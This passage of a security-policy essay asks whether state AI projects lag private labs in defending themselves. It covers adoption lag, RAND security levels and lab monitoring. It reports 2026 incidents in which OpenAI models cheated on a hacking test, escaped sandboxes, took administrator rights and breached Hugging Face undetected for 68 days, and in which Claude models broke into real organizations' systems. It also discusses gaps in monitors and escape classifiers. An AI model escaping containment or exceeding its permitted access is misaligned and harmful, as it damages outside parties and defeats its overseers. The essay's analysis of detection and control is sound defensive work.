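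Security software is particularly useful to attackers because it has wide access and updates frequently. Removing a foreign product closes that route and protects against a sudden cutoff by the American government. Replacing Windows would also stop many existing attack tools, since all 17 toolkits for crossing air gaps that ESET examined in 2021 were made for Windows.

But intruders can break in through Chinese products too. In 2020 the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 reported that hackers had used a previously unknown flaw in remote-access software from Sangfor, another Chinese company, to take over more than 200 servers, many of them at government agencies and Chinese diplomatic missions.

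New domestic software may also have more undiscovered flaws. Researchers around the world have spent decades attacking Windows and reporting what they find, and far fewer have studied Kylin. Kylin and UOS are based on Linux, so they benefit from outside work on the parts they share with it, but not on the parts their makers added. Because the approved list is short, one flaw could affect thousands of offices. Foreign security companies collect data on attacks from customers in many countries, and a Chinese replacement with fewer foreign customers may see less of what American hackers do.

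Substitution is most likely to help against an attacker who relies on a foreign supplier's cooperation or on existing Windows tools. It helps less against an intelligence agency that can get a copy of the Chinese software and study it. AI makes that study faster, but it could also help the defenders, because the Chinese government can ask domestic vendors for their source code and run GLM-5.3 on it before installing the software, while an attacker may have only the compiled program. The defenders lose this advantage if vendors are slow to fix what the model finds, or if the laboratory brings in patches only once a month.

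## Whether state-run projects lag private AI labs

The private labs that build the strongest models are the natural benchmark for how fast a state AI project in either country moves. The labs' own documents from 2026 describe AI defenses that took weeks to deploy and intrusions that went unnoticed for months.

### How the labs use AI on themselves

A lab's products are weak evidence of how it defends itself. Mythos found thousands of flaws for the companies in Project Glasswing, but that doesn't show how much of Anthropic's own code it had checked. The labs' reports on their own systems are better evidence, although the labs published much of this material after embarrassing incidents and outsiders have checked only parts of it.

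Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide security effort that began in early April, the month the company announced Mythos. The security team made stronger defenses the top priority, ahead of research where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and most teams had met their targets by early summer. Anthropic cut the number of accounts with standing access to model weights and blocked all outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default.

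Anthropic uses AI for part of its security work. Its models look for weaknesses in its sandboxes, the sealed environments where it trains and tests models. Anthropic also tells unreleased models to try to break out of the software that separates one virtual machine from another, then patches any flaws they find. An automated reviewer checks changes to infrastructure code before they take effect.

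The labs also monitor their own AI agents, which write code and run experiments with real permissions. A misbehaving agent can look much like an intruder with a stolen account, so the same monitoring could help against both. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes monitoring that reads agents' records afterward from measures that block an action before it happens. In August the company added a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) to its riskier tests. If a model tries to escape, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

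OpenAI now requires monitoring of what its models write while they reason in all reinforcement learning and evaluations where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Staff receive a page for the most serious alerts and must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

Labs can also learn from using a model internally before they release it. In July, OpenAI described a new model that often kept looking for ways to act outside its sandbox, whereas earlier models had stopped and returned to the user. A state project that buys its models gets this kind of warning only if the vendor passes it on.

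### What the labs missed in 2026

The Hugging Face break-in began inside OpenAI about two months before the company understood what was happening. OpenAI's models were trying to cheat on a hacking test, as Kahn and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test*. Many of the sandboxes had no internet access, but the models could install software from an internal server that did.

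On May 12 a model left a note on that server requesting a missing file from other models. Two weeks later a model got the server to fetch things from the internet for it. In June the models gained administrator rights on the server, and on July 4 their heavy use of it caused an outage. OpenAI rebuilt the server, but by July 8 the models had found another way out. They broke into Hugging Face on July 11 and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters on July 19.

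An OpenAI security alert exposed them that day, 68 days after the first note and three days after Hugging Face announced the attack. OpenAI already had monitors that could have helped, but it wasn't running them on these tests. The company estimates its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight.

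One OpenAI team had noticed the notes and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know how significant these were. This kind of failure happened at OpenAI without the compartments that can cause it on a classified network.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations, starting in April. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious program to a public software registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. The two organizations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

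Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* said in a correction that the models didn't escape. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner, Irregular, had left the internet connection open, although Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access. Anthropic found all three incidents within a day of starting its review, so the evidence had been in its records for up to three months.

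Both companies had deliberately reduced the safeguards on the models they were testing, to measure what the models could do. The models they sold had stronger protections. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same test.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had a similar problem. It started a test on July 25 with internet access deliberately switched on, and models from two labs went beyond the simulated networks they were supposed to attack. OpenAI (2026) reports that the institute noticed unusual data transfers on July 28 and contained the activity about an hour later. Three days is much quicker than 68, but the test was short and the institute isn't a classified AI project.

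Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that a handful of users in a private online forum got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it and were still using it two weeks later. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. According to Fortune (2026), the group guessed where the model was from leaked details of Anthropic's past practices and hadn't used it for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it had no evidence of access beyond the contractor's environment, The Next Web reported. None of the three reports describes a theft of the model's weights, which would be more serious than unauthorized use.

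In October, the evaluation group METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developer's intentions. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough and only secondarily because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

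The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. But in that report Anthropic disclosed a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

### Calculating the adoption lag

The adoption lag is a sum of the stages a model goes through, minus any head start:

adoption lag = access + approval + transfer + integration − early access

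Access time runs from the day a capability first exists, usually inside the lab that built it, to the day the lab offers it to trusted partners. Early access is how many days before that offer the government gets the model. Integration is the work of making the model useful once it is inside the state project, such as connecting it to logs.

Suppose the government gets a model 30 days before trusted partners do and needs 14 days to transfer and check it. Assume for now that access and integration take no time. If the tool needs a new authorization to operate (ATO) that takes a year, defenders can use it 365 + 14 − 30 = 349 days after trusted partners get the model. If it inherits an existing approval and needs only 30 days of review, the lag is 30 + 14 − 30 = 14 days.

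The second case is realistic for some networks. Without early access it would take 44 days, close to the 35 days between GPT-5.2's public release and its arrival in Microsoft's classified clouds. But the 35 days don't include approval of a tool built on the model.

Some of the inputs in the next table are invented, but the approval times are within the range reported for ordinary software. Each row changes one thing in the original example, and a month is 30 days throughout.

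| Change | Lag with a new ATO | Lag with an inherited ATO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 349 days | 14 days |
| No early access | 379 days | 44 days |
| The model arrives 60 days after partners get it | 439 days | 104 days |
| Transfer happens entirely during approval | 335 days | 0 days |
| Integration takes 180 days | 529 days | 194 days |
| A new ATO takes 6 months | 164 days | Unchanged |
| A new ATO takes 18 months | 524 days | Unchanged |

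Approval causes most of the delay in the first column. Bringing the model weights in faster would hardly help a project that has to wait a year for approval. Once a project can inherit an approval, integration becomes the biggest risk. Integration might take only days on a new cluster with good logging, but 180 days may be optimistic for an old laboratory, since most federal agencies missed a two-year deadline for their logs.

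Several stages can overlap. Staff can test a model on the low side during the transfer. They can also connect the logs and build the interface using an older model, then swap in the new one. A continuous ATO allows much of the approval work to be done in advance. It is harder to make up for a lack of early access, because staff can't test a model before they receive it.

The table measures the lag behind trusted partners. The lag behind the lab itself also includes the access time. If a lab uses a model for 60 days before sharing it with partners, the lags in the two original cases become 409 and 74 days. Even with instant approval and transfer, the project would be 30 days behind.

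OpenAI also lagged somewhat in deploying its own defenses. It left its reasoning monitors off the July tests, though it was already running them on many training runs and most internal coding work. It could have used them without crossing an air gap or persuading a government official.

### Four kinds of project compared

| Project | Speed | Personnel vetting | Exposure to the internet | Detection |
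|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private lab | Can use its own models before release | Company checks | High for many systems | New models and broad access to logs, but gaps in coverage |
| Government laboratory | Weeks behind with an inherited approval, a year or more with a new one | Security clearances | Low on classified networks | Older models, and compartments may split the logs |
| Private lab under government rules | Already has its own models, but changes may need approval | Clearances for classified work | Low in classified facilities | New models, if the rules let them read the logs |
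| State-directed company | Quick if it builds its own models, slower if it must wait for approved ones | Probably state checks, but practice is mostly secret | Depends on which work officials classify | Little public evidence |

These entries are partly inferences from the rules, because nobody has published a direct comparison. In theory, the private lab under government rules is best placed, because it has the model, the engineers who understand it and staff with clearances. It could lose much of that advantage if an official outside the company had to approve every change to its defenses.

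Clearances are an advantage for the state, especially after the Mythos incident, but Snowden and Teixeira both held clearances when they leaked classified documents. AI monitoring can't replace vetting entirely, because some of a lab's most valuable secrets are ideas about how to train models, which an employee can repeat in conversation without leaving anything in a log. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to reveal some of these ideas.

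### RAND's five security levels

A fairer comparison would match each project with a private lab that faces the same attackers. The research organization RAND (2024) made this easier by defining five security levels for model weights, based on interviews with 32 experts. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacks it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
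|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur attempts | Multifactor login and commercial security tools |
| 2 | Moderate or untargeted attacks by professionals | Weights kept only on servers, and outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | An insider threat program and two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, and four independent layers |
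| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network and eight independent layers |

Level 5 also requires protection equal to the US government's standard for compartmented Top Secret information. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach this level, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community. The experts disagreed most about the top two levels. Some thought Level 3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

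The levels describe protection against theft. Many of the same measures would hinder a saboteur, but a lab could prevent the theft of its weights and still fail to notice that someone had changed its training code. Labs also don't publish their levels, so outsiders can't look them up, according to *Security*, a talk on protecting model weights.

### Isolation or ownership

If isolation causes most of the delay, a private lab that isolated itself would slow down too. The best description of such a lab is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026), a draft from a nonprofit task force with contributions from security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. The task force wants labs, by 2028 or 2029, to be able to reach Security Level 5 (SL5) within six months of deciding to.

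Its design resembles that of a classified network. Staff develop models on an air-gapped network that can span several sites joined by encrypted links. Data from outside stays in a separate staging area until an automated scanner and a person have both checked it. Inside the network, smaller enclaves hold the model weights and run only tested, digitally signed code. Staff go through one of five levels of vetting, and critical operations on the most sensitive models need two people's approval.

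The draft builds on the same NIST catalog of controls that government systems use. A lab that followed it would have to bring in patches and threat data much as a classified laboratory does. RAND's version of Level 5 would also slow repairs, because staff couldn't connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix a critical fault.

Two differences would remain. In the task force's design, the company's chief security officer or a site manager accredits the facility. The person who accepts the risk works for the same company as the people who need the tool, and probably suffers if the defense arrives late. The lab also trains its newest model inside the air gap, so it doesn't have to buy that model or carry it in.

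Suppose an isolated private lab and a government laboratory each need 30 days to approve a new model. The private lab could start on the day its model works and finish on day 30. The government laboratory, with an inherited approval, would finish on day 74, as in the earlier example. But if both needed 14 days to transfer a patch, it would reach them equally late.

Isolation therefore explains much of the delay in getting patches and threat data. The delay in getting new models depends more on who built the model and who must approve it. A state project that trained its own frontier model wouldn't have to wait for a vendor, but it would still have to wait for an authorizing official to approve the model.

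Today's private labs are fast partly because they have not yet isolated themselves. IFP, a think tank, has published a proposal for a national effort to reach Level 5. If labs reach that level, they will lose part of their lead over classified projects but be better protected from the states most likely to attack them.

### The case that state projects lag

A private lab can change its defenses within weeks. Anthropic stopped its cyber tests on July 23, and by August 31, 39 days later, it had built and deployed a new classifier and restarted its internal tests. The classifier can end a task without human approval, so an authorizing official might reasonably treat a similar tool as a significant change. A typical new authorization to operate (ATO) takes at least six months, in which time a private lab could have repeated this cycle four times.

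Labs can also reassign staff and stop work without asking another organization. OpenAI moved staff to security and paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. A state project may have the authority to stop its own training, but it can't order a vendor's engineers to fix a model, and it could lose access to the model in a dispute with the vendor.

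The lag also repeats with every major model that needs a new authorization to operate (ATO), and an insider or an intruder already on the isolated network could exploit it each time.

### The case that they keep up

Some government networks already get strong models quickly. The NSA was using Mythos in April, when nearly all private companies still had no access. In the most favorable row of the adoption-lag table, a classified network with early access and an approved cloud could get a new model on the same day as trusted partners.

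The July incidents also show that having the best models doesn't guarantee quick detection. OpenAI had stronger AI than almost any government and still took 68 days to find its own models moving through its infrastructure. An isolated project might have done better with a year-old monitor that covered every system, if the monitor could recognize the activity.

Isolation would also have limited the damage. If OpenAI had kept the package server off the internet, the models might still have taken it over, but they couldn't have used it to reach Hugging Face. The server worked much like a cross-domain device, but it hadn't undergone the laboratory tests that the NSA requires for such devices.

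This second case is weaker on speed than on security. A government laboratory that buys its models will almost certainly use older ones than the lab that built them. The gap could be a few weeks or more than a year, depending mostly on how long approval takes. But private labs' greater exposure and incomplete monitoring may make them easier to break into or sabotage than the government laboratory.

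### What nobody has measured

No lab publishes when it first used each model for defense, or what share of its systems its monitors cover. Outside reviewers see more but can't always report it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a report on how much AI speeds up the company's research, lacks most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic removed it, saying it wanted to avoid helping competitors.

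Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in an external pilot review of the risks from their internal agents, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. No comparable public review covers AI agents on classified networks.

Counting known failures would be misleading for the same reason. Private labs may look worse partly because they make more of their failures public. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their incidents within days of finding them, while an agency that found an AI agent loose on a classified network would probably keep it secret.

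A direct test could help settle whether state-run projects lag private labs. According to Ondrejka, Memorandum 11 called for a national security AI test range, if Congress funds it. The range could hold two copies of the same training cluster. One would follow classified rules and use a model that is out of date by the usual delay, and the other would work like a private lab and use the newest model. Testers would attack both from outside, plant the same sabotage in both training runs, and count the days until someone noticed. Ondrejka also wants the government to report how long defenders take to assess live incidents.
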